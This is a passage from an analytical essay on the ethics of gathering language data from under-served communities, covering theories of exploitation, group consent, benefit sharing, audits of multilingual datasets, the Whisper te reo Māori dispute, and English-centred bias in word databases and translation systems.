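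Vrousalis objects that a competitive price can be exploitative. He imagines a society in which women so outnumber men that women work long hours raising babies while men work little for high salaries. The market is competitive, but the men still seem to exploit the women. The ten thousand speakers may be in a similar position, because the fee stays low when many poor people compete for it. Wertheimer conceded that a non-exploitative price may still be unjust, all things considered. His test is also hard to apply to languages whose data has only ever had one buyer.

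### Domination

The political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation as using another's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to extract a net benefit (*Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, 2013). On his account, someone is vulnerable to another person if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. His example is a person stuck in a deep pit while someone above holds a rope. He doesn't think the price determines whether someone is being exploited, since exploitation can occur even when the price is fair and the exploiter doesn't intend to exploit anyone.

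On this view, we need to know why the speakers agreed and what the developer could have withheld. A student who records for pocket money and could easily refuse is not dominated, however low the fee. But the developer has power over speakers if their village clinic is about to depend on its speech system and it will include the local language only if people record for it. Raising the fee to $108 would not remove that power. A single hour with a stranger is hardly a systematic relationship, but a developer that returns every year as the main source of paid work could have one with the speakers.

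Richard Arneson objects that using someone's vulnerability is often harmless. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger, and nobody minds if the price is normal. Exploitation therefore seems to require unfairness. Vrousalis replies that having power over someone is domination only when that power becomes the person's reason for acting. Doctors have power over patients, but good doctors help them act for the sake of their health. This suggests that a language project exploits a community when its developer relies on people having nowhere else to go, rather than helping them do what they already wanted to do with their language.

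Vrousalis's theory of exploitation fits web scraping badly. *How exploiters dominate* (Vrousalis, 2021) describes exploitation as "a dividend of servitude" and measures that servitude in labour time or effort. A company that copies old blog posts doesn't get anyone to do any work. It may be taking what isn't its own, but Vrousalis distinguishes theft from exploitation.

### Respect

In *Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong* (2003), the philosopher Ruth Sample argues that exploiters fail to respect the value of the people they deal with. They can do this by neglecting what people need for their well-being, by taking advantage of an injustice, or by putting up for sale some part of a person's being that should not be sold.

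A collector following Sample would ask whether the speakers can meet their basic needs, and whether they accept $10 because an earlier government took their land or kept them out of good schools. The collector would also check what is on the recordings, since selling an hour of chat about football is no insult, but selling a funeral song may be. Sample later acknowledged that selling the wrong thing is not exploitation by itself, and that people usually do it because of some earlier vulnerability.

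It is hard to say how much a buyer must pay to treat a seller with respect. Someone who buys an apple from a poor stallholder does not have to cover her needs for a year, or perhaps even for a day. A builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down profits from an injustice without doing anything wrong. By analogy, a developer who pays a decent rate in a formerly colonised country is not exploiting anyone merely because of the country's history.

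Hillel Steiner's theory is more precise on this point. He thinks exploitation occurs when an earlier injustice causes one side to gain more, and the other less, than they otherwise would have. If the speakers settle for $10 because they were dispossessed, the developer exploits them even if it had no part in the dispossession. The history behind the data colonialism thesis therefore matters when judging whether a price is exploitative, although nobody can calculate what the speakers would have charged in a just world.

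### Who controls later uses

The example has not yet covered what happens to the recordings afterwards. The table applies the three theories to three possible arrangements.

| Theory | Developer owns the recordings | Speakers' association licenses each use | Anyone may use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair price | $10 must cover every future use, so it is more likely to be too low | $10 covers one use, and speakers can charge again | Speakers cannot charge for later uses |
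| Domination | Developer can withhold the data and the tools built on it | Speakers can refuse, or go to a rival | Nobody can withhold the data, but rich firms can do most with it |
| Respect | Developer can put voices to uses the speakers would hate | Speakers can keep private or sacred speech out | Nobody can stop degrading uses |

Suppose that after two years the developer licenses the recordings to another company for $200,000. If the developer owns them, the speakers get nothing. If an association controls them and keeps half of the money, each speaker receives $200, twenty times the original fee.

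Giving the speakers control would also make the dataset worth less to the developer, perhaps $40,000, because it would have to ask permission for each new use. At a fee of $10 each, the developer would still gain $35,000, so it could afford to give them control. But it could not also pay them $108 each, which would cost $54,000. The speakers might have to choose between a higher fee now and control over later uses. All three theories give them some reason to want control, and the domination theory gives them the most.

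### The case for collecting anyway

The best defence of collection starts with the fact that copying data does not use it up, as Mejias and Couldry concede. The speakers in the example are also $4 better off. Exclusion does harm, as Occhini and colleagues argue, and Helm and colleagues write that many speakers of languages such as Kiswahili regard digital representation as "an urgent project".

The defence is stronger if a company may ignore a language altogether, and few people think every developer must build a speech recogniser for every language. If staying away is permissible, and the speakers prefer $10 to nothing, it is hard to see how paying them $10 could be worse than staying away. Philosophers call the idea that such a deal cannot be worse than no deal the "non-worseness claim". It covers deals that are voluntary, benefit both sides and harm nobody else, where the stronger party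 has a right not to deal at all.

*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) points out that Wertheimer formulated the claim but rejected it. Matt Zwolinski has defended it, arguing that it is unfair to place extra duties on the one party that helps when that party is already doing more than morality requires. In the example, critics attack the developer who paid $10 but not the developers who never came.

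Faraci replies that this argument confuses whether an employer acts wrongly with whether outsiders should stop it. An employer who pays unfairly low wages can wrong a worker even if a ban would cost the worker the job. An act can also be wrong even if it leads to a better outcome. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five. A critic can therefore call the $10 deal exploitative without wanting anyone to ban it. Allen Wood argued in 1995 that blocking exploitative deals can leave vulnerable people worse off, whereas giving them resources makes them harder to exploit. For under-served languages, that might mean public money for speakers to build their own datasets.

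This still leaves the question of what the developer owes. In *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022), Michael Kates argues that an employer must pay a non-exploitative wage even though it had no duty to hire anyone. He thinks the two sides should divide the surplus in proportion to the strength of their claims, regardless of what the worker would have accepted. Kates does not say how strong the claims are. But the 500 speakers get $2 for every $100 that goes to the developer, which would be proportionate only if their claim were a fiftieth as strong as the developer's. That is hard to believe, because the dataset would not exist without them.

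Derek Parfit's *Acts and Outcomes* (1996) describes a case with the same structure, though it isn't about exploitation. A person can make a great sacrifice to save one of a stranger's arms, or make the same sacrifice to save both. He may do nothing, but if he is prepared to make the sacrifice, it is wrong to save only one arm. Doing something can thus be worse than doing nothing when a better option requires no greater sacrifice.

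Parfit's case applies best to control of the data. Once the developer has paid for the recordings, it can give the speakers a complete copy for almost nothing, and refusing is rather like saving only one arm when one could save both. Parfit's case does not show that the developer owes a fee of $108, because that would cost it $49,000 more. The defence of collection is therefore weakest where developers keep exclusive control simply out of habit.

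The non-worseness claim, that exploiting people is no worse than ignoring them, may also mean that ignoring them is worse than we thought. Landstrom, in *The Nonworseness Claim and Oppressive Double Binds*, reports that Brian Berkey accepts one version of the claim and concludes that if a sweatshop owner does wrong, the workers cannot be the only people wronged. The others presumably include equally poor people whom nobody hired. By this reasoning, companies and governments that leave millions of speakers out of language technology would be at fault. The argument is weaker where speakers have no use for the technology, as Bird found in Arnhem Land.

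Landstrom's own reply is that the weaker party faces an "oppressive double bind", the philosopher Sukaina Hirji's term for a choice in which people help to maintain their own oppression whichever option they take. Speakers who refuse the $10 may leave their language without tools, while those who accept it help to make $10 the going rate. Their consent is real, but the situation still works against them. Landstrom argues that people who benefit from an unjust structure have a duty not to put its victims in such a position.

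### When one person's consent affects others

The non-worseness claim applies only to deals that harm nobody else, and data about a group often affects people who never agreed to anything. The best-known example is the dispute between the Havasupai and Arizona State University. Members of the tribe gave blood for diabetes research, and scientists later used it for other studies, including work on schizophrenia. The consent form allowed research on "behavioral/medical disorders", which is broad enough to include schizophrenia. In 2003 a tribal member, Carletta Tilousi, learned at a doctoral student's talk at the university how widely scientists had used the samples.

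Some of that research concerned inbreeding, and some supported the theory that the Havasupai's ancestors came from Asia, which contradicts the tribe's account that they originated in the Grand Canyon. The dispute ended in a settlement with 41 tribe members, so no court decided what the consent form had allowed.

Part of the wrong was that the university did not ask each donor for permission before each new study. But individual consent would not have been enough, because Havasupai who never gave blood had as much at stake in a paper about the tribe's origins as those who did, and donors could not consent on their behalf.

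With recordings from 500 speakers, a developer can build a system that transcribes everyone else who speaks the language, including those who refused to take part. A story that one person is willing to record may belong to a whole clan by local custom. In small communities, people may also recognise each other in data that a developer considers anonymous.

Asking a group for consent also has problems. Leaders with a veto could silence a member who wants to record her own life, and no organization could consent for all speakers of a language as large as Nigerian Pidgin. Group consent therefore makes most sense where a community is small and has a way of making decisions that its members accept. It also matters more for shared stories than for sentences about the weather. Even then, it should be required as well as individual consent, not instead of it.

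### Sharing the benefits

Medical researchers have argued for decades about what a study owes the community that hosts it. In the 1990s, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which publishes ethical guidelines for health research, adopted a standard called "reasonable availability". It required sponsors to make any successful product reasonably available to the population in which they had tested it. This rules out testing a drug in a poor country and selling it only in rich ones.

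Participants at a 2001 conference on research in developing countries, including the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, proposed "fair benefits" instead. Drawing on Wertheimer, they argued that exploitation depends on how much people receive, whereas reasonable availability specifies only what kind of thing they receive. Most early trials produce no drug, and a community might prefer a clinic or training for nurses. The fair benefits standard counts all benefits during and after the study, and the community decides whether they are enough. The participants also called for a public record of past agreements so that communities could compare terms.

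In the example, reasonable availability would require the developer to offer the speakers a working speech recogniser at a price they can afford. This requirement is clear, and many speakers would value the recogniser more than a slightly higher fee. But if the developer only adds the recordings to the training data of a huge general model, there may be no separate product to share. The standard also does not help people who do not want a recogniser. Under fair benefits, the speakers could ask for a school archive, a share of the revenue or paid jobs.

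The fair benefits standard has a weakness, which is that it leaves the amount of benefit to bargaining. Alex London and Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that poor communities could end up bidding against each other, with sponsors choosing the one that asks for least. A public record of agreements might even help sponsors find that community. Developers could choose among hundreds of under-served languages in the same way. Reasonable availability is a cruder rule, but it sets a minimum that nobody can bargain away. The two standards can be combined by guaranteeing access to any resulting tool and negotiating further benefits. Some data licences now include benefit-sharing terms.

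### Diversity as a resource

All these standards treat a community's difference as something valuable to be paid for. Helm and colleagues question this, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, author of *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). Young warned against treating diversity as something that "enriches me" or as a way to make an institution perform better. She thought diversity was about how different people can live together as full participants. A developer could pay $108 an hour, share the tool and still be interested in the speakers only because their sentences improve its model.

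*Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014) treats oppression as a condition of groups and divides it into exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. These categories help to separate the possible wrongs in using a community's data. A company that ignores a language leaves its speakers marginalised. If it then collects their data on poor terms, it may be replacing marginalisation with exploitation, which is why the non-worseness claim is hard to dismiss. Cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group's experience becomes the norm for everyone, is close to ethnocentrism. Payment does not remove it, because a developer can pay speakers a fair price for recordings and still sort the recordings into categories made for English.

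The anthropologist Anna Tsing's *On Nonscalability* (2012) helps explain why this happens. Tsing defines scalability as the ability to expand without changing the framework. Her main example is the European plantation in the Americas. Planters replaced local people and plants with enslaved workers and imported crops that they could add in any number, and they made a profit because their accounts left out the killing and slavery. Tsing contrasts "meaningful" diversity, which can change things, with diversity that fits into existing standards. Adding a two-hundredth language to a translation system while keeping the same design and test sentences only fits the language into existing standards. The addition would be meaningful if the new speakers could change what the system does.

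This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Sharing a design cuts the cost of each new language, and many small languages would get nothing if each needed its own design. *Another Scalability is Possible!*, a reply to Tsing, proposes "cosmolocal" scaling, in which local groups adapt their work to local conditions and collaborate through global networks. This would suit a speech recogniser, since groups can share the code while the recordings stay with the community. It is harder to apply to large language models, which developers usually train by pooling text from many communities in one place.

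## Where language data comes from: audits of datasets

To judge whether a dataset exploits anyone, we need to know whose words it contains, who copied them and on what terms. Developers often don't provide this information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the origins of the text behind most large models as "thinly documented". Outside researchers can fill some of the gap by auditing a dataset, which means checking a sample of its contents and tracing their sources. An auditor can find that a file labelled Hawaiian holds a Ghanaian language, or that a website's terms forbade copying. But the files don't show whether the copying harmed the speakers or whether they would have agreed to it.

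### How auditors check a language file

Auditors read random samples because nobody can read billions of lines. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited five public collections that researchers had compiled with software, mostly from Common Crawl. They recruited 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages. For each language checked, the volunteers marked each of 100 random lines as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all (a string of product codes, say). In the three collections that pair sentences with translations, they also marked wrong translations. They used dictionaries and web searches for languages that none of them spoke.

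People who do not speak a language can audit its data better than one might expect. On part of one collection, they agreed with speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was usable. That is enough to catch a file of junk, but not to judge whether a sentence sounds natural, and the volunteers had no label for "correct but unnatural". A sample of 100 lines also gives only a rough estimate. If half the lines are good, the true share in the file could easily be 40% or 60%, though if none are, the file is almost certainly useless.

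In 15 of the 205 language files, the volunteers found no correct sentence at all. In 87, fewer than half the lines were usable.

| Collection | Languages checked | Languages with under half usable | Usable lines, averaged by language | Usable lines, averaged by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 44 | 29% | 54% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 19 | 24% | 51% |
| mC4 | 48 | 9 | 72% | 93% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
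| OSCAR | 51 | 11 | 87% | 99% |

Averaging quality by sentence hides poor text in smaller languages because large languages supply most of the sentences. In mC4, more than 63% of sentences come from eight large languages whose text is nearly perfect, so a developer who checks the collection as a whole will think it is fine.

Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 is Twi, from Ghana, and much of the text labeled Shona is Kinyarwanda. In another collection, built from a Jehovah's Witnesses website, the file for Zambian Sign Language pairs English sentences with copies of themselves. Kreutzer and colleagues warn of "representation washing," in which a collection that lists many small languages gives an impression of progress, though speakers of those languages will never notice any.

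The best defence of collecting language data is that speakers get useful tools in return, and poor-quality files weaken that defence. Across 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit results with the quality of a translation model trained on similar data. The model's quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines, 0.66 with the size of the file, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. When the researchers filtered the noisy files with a strong language classifier, the median share of correct lines rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also removed more than three-quarters of the correct lines.

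These problems persist. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, repeated the method for Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. They sampled 100 of the 8.7 million English–Lombard sentence pairs listed in the translation collection named after Meta's No Language Left Behind project, and only one was usable. Nearly every pair was good in a collection of about 6,000 sentences translated by hand. But a classifier found no Eastern Lombard spelling in that collection, so a tool built from it would probably serve speakers in Milan better than those in Brescia.

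*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends auditing each language in a collection separately, because a collection described as professionally translated may include a language whose data was machine-translated and checked by one person. Total hours of recorded speech can also mislead. In one collection covered by *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025), Igbo had nearly nine hours of recordings, but only about a minute had passed validation.

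### Wikipedia and the return of bad translations

Wikipedia is often one of the largest sources of free text in a small language, but its articles are not always written by speakers. Signoroni and Rychlý sampled 100 Lombard lines from CulturaX, a large web collection, and found that 93 were boilerplate, nearly all of it from short Wikipedia articles that bots had written about towns and public transport stations.

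Machine translation causes a worse problem because its errors can end up in the data used to train later systems. A well-meaning contributor who does not speak a language translates English articles into it with a weak system and posts the results. A crawler copies the articles, and a classifier labels them as genuine text. The next translation system is trained on them, mistakes included, and other contributors use it to write more articles. Millions of other pages dilute the bad translations in a big language, but a small language may have little other text to train on. In 2025 Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its administrator had complained that nearly all its articles came from people who did not speak Greenlandic, many of them using machine translation.

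Wrong labels can spread from one dataset to another. The Wikipedia in Alemannic, a group of German dialects, uses a code that the international standard assigns to a form of Albanian. A widely used language classifier was trained on Wikipedia, so OSCAR has a file labelled as Albanian that contains Alemannic text.

It is unclear how much of the text in small languages is now machine translation, and Kreutzer and colleagues named this as an important gap in their audit. A volunteer can easily spot Twi in a Hawaiian file, but it takes a fluent speaker to notice that a grammatical sentence sounds unnatural.

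### Tracing licences

Auditors who study permission have to work backwards from a dataset to its sources. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, did this for 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, the stage at which they train a model further on examples of the behaviour they want. For each dataset, they:

1. collected every licence that hosting sites and papers mentioned;
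2. looked for one that the dataset's makers had given to the data, and not only to the accompanying code;
3. identified the type of licence, or marked it as unspecified;
4. recorded whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or required people to share adaptations on the same terms, and took the strictest terms if there were several licences.

The main hosting sites listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets, and the auditors reduced this to 30% by tracing the licences. Hugging Face showed looser terms than the makers had set for 27% of the datasets, and the code-sharing site GitHub did so for 29%. The auditors think this often happened because people mistook a code licence for a data licence.

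Even a correct licence may come from someone who wrote none of the text. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger audit by the same initiative, which therefore also recorded the terms of the original sources. The audit covered nearly 4,000 public datasets in 608 languages. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text by volume had at least one source that restricted commercial use. For speech, the figures were 33% of datasets and 78% of hours.

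Many of these restrictions on text come from OpenAI's rule against using its models' output to build competing models, so a restriction is not necessarily meant to protect speakers. The audit puts this rule in the same category as a ban a community archive might place on selling its stories.

Rules that protect publishers can also leave a small language with very little usable data. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) found about 7 million words of Hausa text and 170,000 of Fongbe, a language of Benin. Hausa has 80 to 100 million speakers and Fongbe about 2 million, so the amount of text per speaker is similar, but a model needs a lot of text however few people speak the language. About 134,000 of the Fongbe words come from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, whose terms forbid machine learning. A developer who obeys them has about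 36,000 words left, plus some 195,000 Fongbe-French sentence pairs and 61 hours of recorded speech with French translations.

Adjovi and colleagues add that developers scraped web text in both languages without explicit consent from the communities. The publisher's terms don't fix this, because they give a veto to the Jehovah's Witnesses but not to Fongbe speakers. The survey relies on the datasets' documentation, not the files, so some of the words it counts may be mislabelled or machine-translated.

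*BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026), a similar survey of more than 200 datasets in Indian languages, reports licences and limits on use where available but does not rank datasets by quality. It counts multilingual datasets under a single heading, "Indic Languages", and warns that this may hide uneven coverage that favours the bigger languages. The catalogue is useful to developers who want to know what is available and on what terms, but speakers who want to know whether anyone asked permission would need a separate record of how the makers recruited people and what they told them.

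### How website owners refuse

Website owners can refuse copying through a file called robots.txt, which tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open Swiss language model, checked these files in January 2025 and removed pages whose owners now blocked AI crawlers, even if a crawler had copied them as early as 2013. This respects the wishes of owners who objected only after their pages were copied. But *Apertus* treated a missing file as permission. Newspapers have staff who know about robots.txt, while a volunteer who runs a village website may never have heard of it. A storyteller whose words appear on someone else's site cannot use the file to block crawlers.

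Auditors also miss some of the ways people refuse the use of their data. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of a dataset of images and captions, reports that people expressed restrictions through image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks, and that different methods of detecting these restrictions flagged mostly different items. An audit that uses only one method will therefore overstate how much of a dataset was collected with consent.

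### Who makes the datasets

Longpre and colleagues recorded where the makers of each dataset were based. African and South American organisations produced less than 0.2% of the content in each of text, speech and video, while North American and European organisations produced 93% of the text. The team measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country contributes equally and close to 1 if one country contributes nearly everything. It was 0.92 for text and 0.86 for speech. Neither figure had changed significantly since 2013, although the number of countries and languages had risen every year, because the new contributions were too small to change the overall shares.

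The pattern is similar among researchers. For *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023), Held, Harris and colleagues used software to extract authors' institutions and the languages they studied from about 58,000 papers on language technology. Institutions in Western Europe and in countries that British settlers colonised, such as the United States, have published more than 60% of the papers throughout the field's seven decades. This supports the view that old inequalities persist in the field, but it does not show how any institution treated the speakers it worked with.

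Some of the shortage comes from neglect rather than speakers' refusal. Marivate borrows the term "language data flaring", which compares African recordings and documents that sit unused in archives to the natural gas that oil companies burn off as waste. For Fongbe, Adjovi and colleagues point to the archives of Benin's national broadcaster, government publications and material at the University of Abomey-Calavi.

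### What Meta and Google collect

The big companies' language programmes use scraped, donated and paid-for data. Meta's No Language Left Behind produced a translation model for 200 languages in 2022, mainly from text mined automatically from the web, plus a small set of sentences translated by hand. For speech, Meta used recordings of people reading the New Testament, which were available in more than 1,100 languages. In 2025 its Omnilingual ASR (automatic speech recognition) project extended coverage to more than 1,600 languages, partly by working with local organisations that paid speakers to make recordings. Marivate, citing the project, estimates that at least 150 African languages now have some speech recognition.

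Meta has promised to connect people in their native languages, and when Google announced its thousand-language programme in 2022, it said it aimed to include billions of people. Neither statement is evidence that a given community wanted a model.

Google's first speech model for the programme was trained on about 12 million hours of audio, nearly all from YouTube, which Google owns. According to Longpre and colleagues, YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even for videos released under a permissive licence. The same terms let Google use uploads for purposes connected with YouTube's business, which may include training AI. A woman who uploads her grandmother's songs has agreed to these terms, whether or not she read them, but her grandmother has not. Other developers copy from YouTube anyway, and it supplies 69% of the speech in the public datasets that Longpre and colleagues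 audited.

Companies publish some of their datasets but keep most of the training data for their products private. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that private data might fill some of the gaps they found in public data. It might equally contain more material that people would have refused to give, and outsiders can't check either possibility.

### Whisper and the Māori language

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech in many languages and translates it into English. OpenAI reported training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours (about 0.2%) in te reo Māori, the Māori language. OpenAI released the model for anyone to use but kept the recordings private.

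In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected to Whisper on behalf of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech tools. Their main questions, which the programmer Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something new from the data and release that openly.

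Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said that AI tools could help to revive Indigenous languages, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. But he thought Māori should decide whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, speaks their language. Te Hiku had already turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

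The question of who had the right to release the model remains, even though OpenAI's defenders could argue that the recordings were already online and that Māori speakers got a free tool that any of them could build on. A community can at least press a company to withdraw a model it has kept to itself, but nobody can withdraw a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

On Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that Whisper's developers work with Māori on the use of their data and retrain the model without the Māori recordings. Another user, who was helping to maintain the model's page, confirmed that the audio came from scraping the web and said that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because only it had the dataset.

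He suggested a workaround. Before Whisper transcribes a recording, it predicts a marker for the language. A user can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero so that the model never chooses Māori as the language of a transcript. This stops Māori transcripts on that user's machine, but the model's weights still reflect the 1,381 hours, and other users can leave Māori enabled.

OpenAI did not respond to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's request for comment in April 2023. The foundation's article could cite only a general statement on the company's website about working with industry leaders and policymakers to make AI trustworthy. In the Hugging Face discussion, Mahelona said that he and his colleagues wanted to know what the recordings were, where they came from and how OpenAI had obtained them, but were not asking for access to them.

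Other communities have been able to do more when they could identify their material. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America, once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from its work. Te Hiku could not make such a specific demand because OpenAI had not said which recordings it used.

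## Languages fitted to English: inspecting word databases and translation systems

A developer can collect a language's words with permission, check every line and still build a system that gets the language wrong. In *Diversity and Language Technology*, Paula Helm and colleagues argue that this happens when a system's structure suits English better than the languages added later. Helm, who also worked on WeNet, wrote the paper with Gábor Bella and Fausto Giunchiglia, who build multilingual word databases, and the anthropologist Gertraud Koch.

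The evidence here comes from inspecting word databases and running sentences through translation systems. These methods can show that a system cannot represent a distinction or that it made a particular mistake, but not how often it makes mistakes or whether speakers noticed or cared.

### Techno-linguistic bias

Helm and colleagues call the problem "techno-linguistic bias". A technology has this bias if its design makes it handle some languages less accurately than others, so that speakers of the disadvantaged languages have to simplify or adapt what they say to fit a default taken from a privileged language. A database with no way to record a distinction made in Hausa is biased in this sense, because adding more Hausa words would not fix it. The term does not cover a speech recogniser that does badly in Hausa only because it was trained on too few Hausa recordings, a problem that more data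 would fix.

In 2024 Helm and colleagues published a revised version in *Ethics and Information Technology*. They kept the definition but renamed the problem "language modeling bias". The new name is slightly misleading, because it still covers dictionaries and translation systems as well as language models.

The revised version adds examples from language models. Most developers use software that splits words into pieces based on how often the pieces occur, and models then need more training text for languages that build long words from many parts. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, predicted words best in languages that put the verb first. It did worse on the far more common word orders, including the subject–verb–object order of English. So a design can favour some languages without favouring English, and not every bias of this kind is ethnocentric.

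### Five words for rice

The clearest examples come from multilingual word databases, which link words with the same meaning across languages. Many of their builders started from Princeton WordNet, a database that sorts English words into roughly 100,000 meanings, and attached the words of other languages to those meanings. This was practical because no similar resource covered as many meanings as precisely.

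Swahili speakers call raw rice *mchele* and cooked rice *wali*. Japanese speakers distinguish *kome* (raw), *gohan* (cooked) and *genmai* (brown rice). English speakers use "rice" for all of these, so a database built on English meanings links all five words to one entry. A program that looks up the Japanese equivalent of *wali* gets all three Japanese words, with nothing to tell them apart. Only two of the six Swahili–Japanese pairs that the database allows are right. Linking the two languages through English loses a distinction that exists in both.

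The problem is worse for a word with no English counterpart, because the database has no place for it. Helm and colleagues give the example of *malga*, a type of mountain restaurant in the Italian Alps.

A lexical gap is a concept that one language has a word for and another does not. In *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) count a concept as a gap if speakers can express it only by freely combining words. "Elder brother" is a fixed phrase, so it is not a gap in English. "Father's elder brother" is a free combination, so English has a gap where Northern Sami has the word *eahki*. Every language has gaps. Korean, for example, has no word for rice in general. In a study of 198 family relationships, Khishigsuren and colleagues recorded 32 words and 154 gaps for English, against 64 words and 128 gaps for Kannada, a language of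 southern India. Linking family words across languages through English would therefore lose many distinctions.

Helm and colleagues also use the Māori word *teina* as an example, but they reverse its meaning. They define it as a man's elder brother or a woman's elder sister. According to Te Aka Māori Dictionary, *teina* means a man's younger brother or a woman's younger sister, and the word for the elder one is *tuakana*. The mistake remains in the journal version. It does not damage the argument, because English has no single word for either relationship, but it shows how easily researchers can misdescribe a language they don't speak.

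### The elder brother who is younger

Helm and colleagues report that a widely used translation system mistranslated "My brother is three years younger than me" into Hungarian. Hungarian speakers normally say *bátyám* for "my elder brother" and *öcsém* for "my younger brother", and rarely use the general word for a brother. The system chose *bátyám*, which produced "my elder brother is three years younger than me". It made the same mistake in Japanese, Korean and Mongolian. Only men use the Korean word it chose, *hyeong*, for their brothers, so the translation also made the speaker male.

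They explain that the system picked a word because it was common in its training text, even though "younger" later in the sentence should have ruled it out. "This rice is tasty" came out in Swahili as a sentence about raw rice, apparently for the same reason.

These mistakes fit the definition of techno-linguistic bias less well than the rice database does, because the system's structure allows it to write *öcsém*. Better use of context would fix the sentence.

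Translation through a third language, called a pivot, is a different matter. Text that pairs French directly with Italian is scarcer than text that pairs either with English, so some systems translate in two steps. Helm and colleagues tried a French sentence about a female cousin who married a tall man:

1. The French word *cousine* tells the reader that the cousin is a woman.
2. The English word "cousin" does not.
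3. The Italian step has to choose between *cugino* (male) and *cugina* (female), and it chose *cugino*.

The Italian sentence is grammatical, so its reader cannot tell from it that anything went wrong. Improving the second step would not help, because the cousin's gender was lost before that step. The developer would have to translate directly or pass on the gender separately.

Translating through English explains why the gender was lost, but not why the system then chose the masculine form. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports that every system tested preferred masculine forms when translating job titles from Basque, which does not mark gender on them, into languages that do. Translating through Basque instead would presumably give the same result.

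### Whether current models still make these mistakes

Translation has improved a lot since Khishigsuren and colleagues reported the brother error in 2022. Recent tests, which looked at writing rather than translation, suggest that family words are still difficult.

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five open-weight models (which anyone can download) to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Some prompts spelled out the relationship, such as "my father's elder brother" (*tau* in Hindi). A program checked whether each reply contained an accepted term. The best model, GLM-5.1 from China, succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 35% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 24% for Meta's Llama 3.3.

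GPT-OSS chose the right word from four options 91% of the time but produced it in only 36% of the matching attempts. The wrong options were not especially close to the right one, which made choosing easier. The checking program was also strict. It failed all 162 of Llama's Korean messages because they were written in Latin letters, and it may have rejected some valid regional forms. The scores therefore understate what the models know, though a person who wants to invite an uncle still needs the right word in the message. The test also left out the strongest commercial models.

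In Hindi, the models got words for the father's side of the family right more often than words for the mother's side, by an average of 43 percentage points. GPT-OSS, for instance, addressed a maternal grandmother as a paternal one. In Korean the difference was only 4 points.

More capable models have similar trouble. In *Multilingual in Name Only*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 stories in Urdu, and native speakers marked the errors. Misused family words were the most common type of contradiction between a sentence and its context. For instance, DeepSeek wrote a story about a visit to the mother's family but used *dadi amma*, a name for the father's mother, for the grandmother there.

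Adeeba and colleagues think such errors come from meanings anchored in English, where one word covers both grandmothers. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the models choose the word for the father's mother, since "grandmother" favours neither side. As with the Hungarian words for "brother", the models may be choosing the more frequent word.

Language models also seem to keep some distinctions that an English-based database loses. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so researchers can align two languages and measure how close a word is to its nearest neighbour in the other. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) did this for Korean and English in thousands of variations. In at least 94% of them, words with no equivalent in the other language matched their nearest neighbours less closely than other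 words did, so the models had not completely fitted these words into the other language's categories.

### Why English became the default

Word databases in other languages follow English partly for historical reasons. *Layers of technology in pluriversal design* (Koch, Bella and colleagues, 2024) describes how English dictionaries went online first and European projects then fitted other languages to the English structure. India later built a network of word databases with Hindi at the centre.

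Helm and colleagues also blame researchers' incentives. Reviewers long treated work on English as general and work on other languages as niche. When interest in under-served languages grew in the 2010s, a paper was most likely to earn prestige if it covered many languages at once, used neural networks and needed little help from speakers. These incentives reward what Tsing would call scalable diversity.

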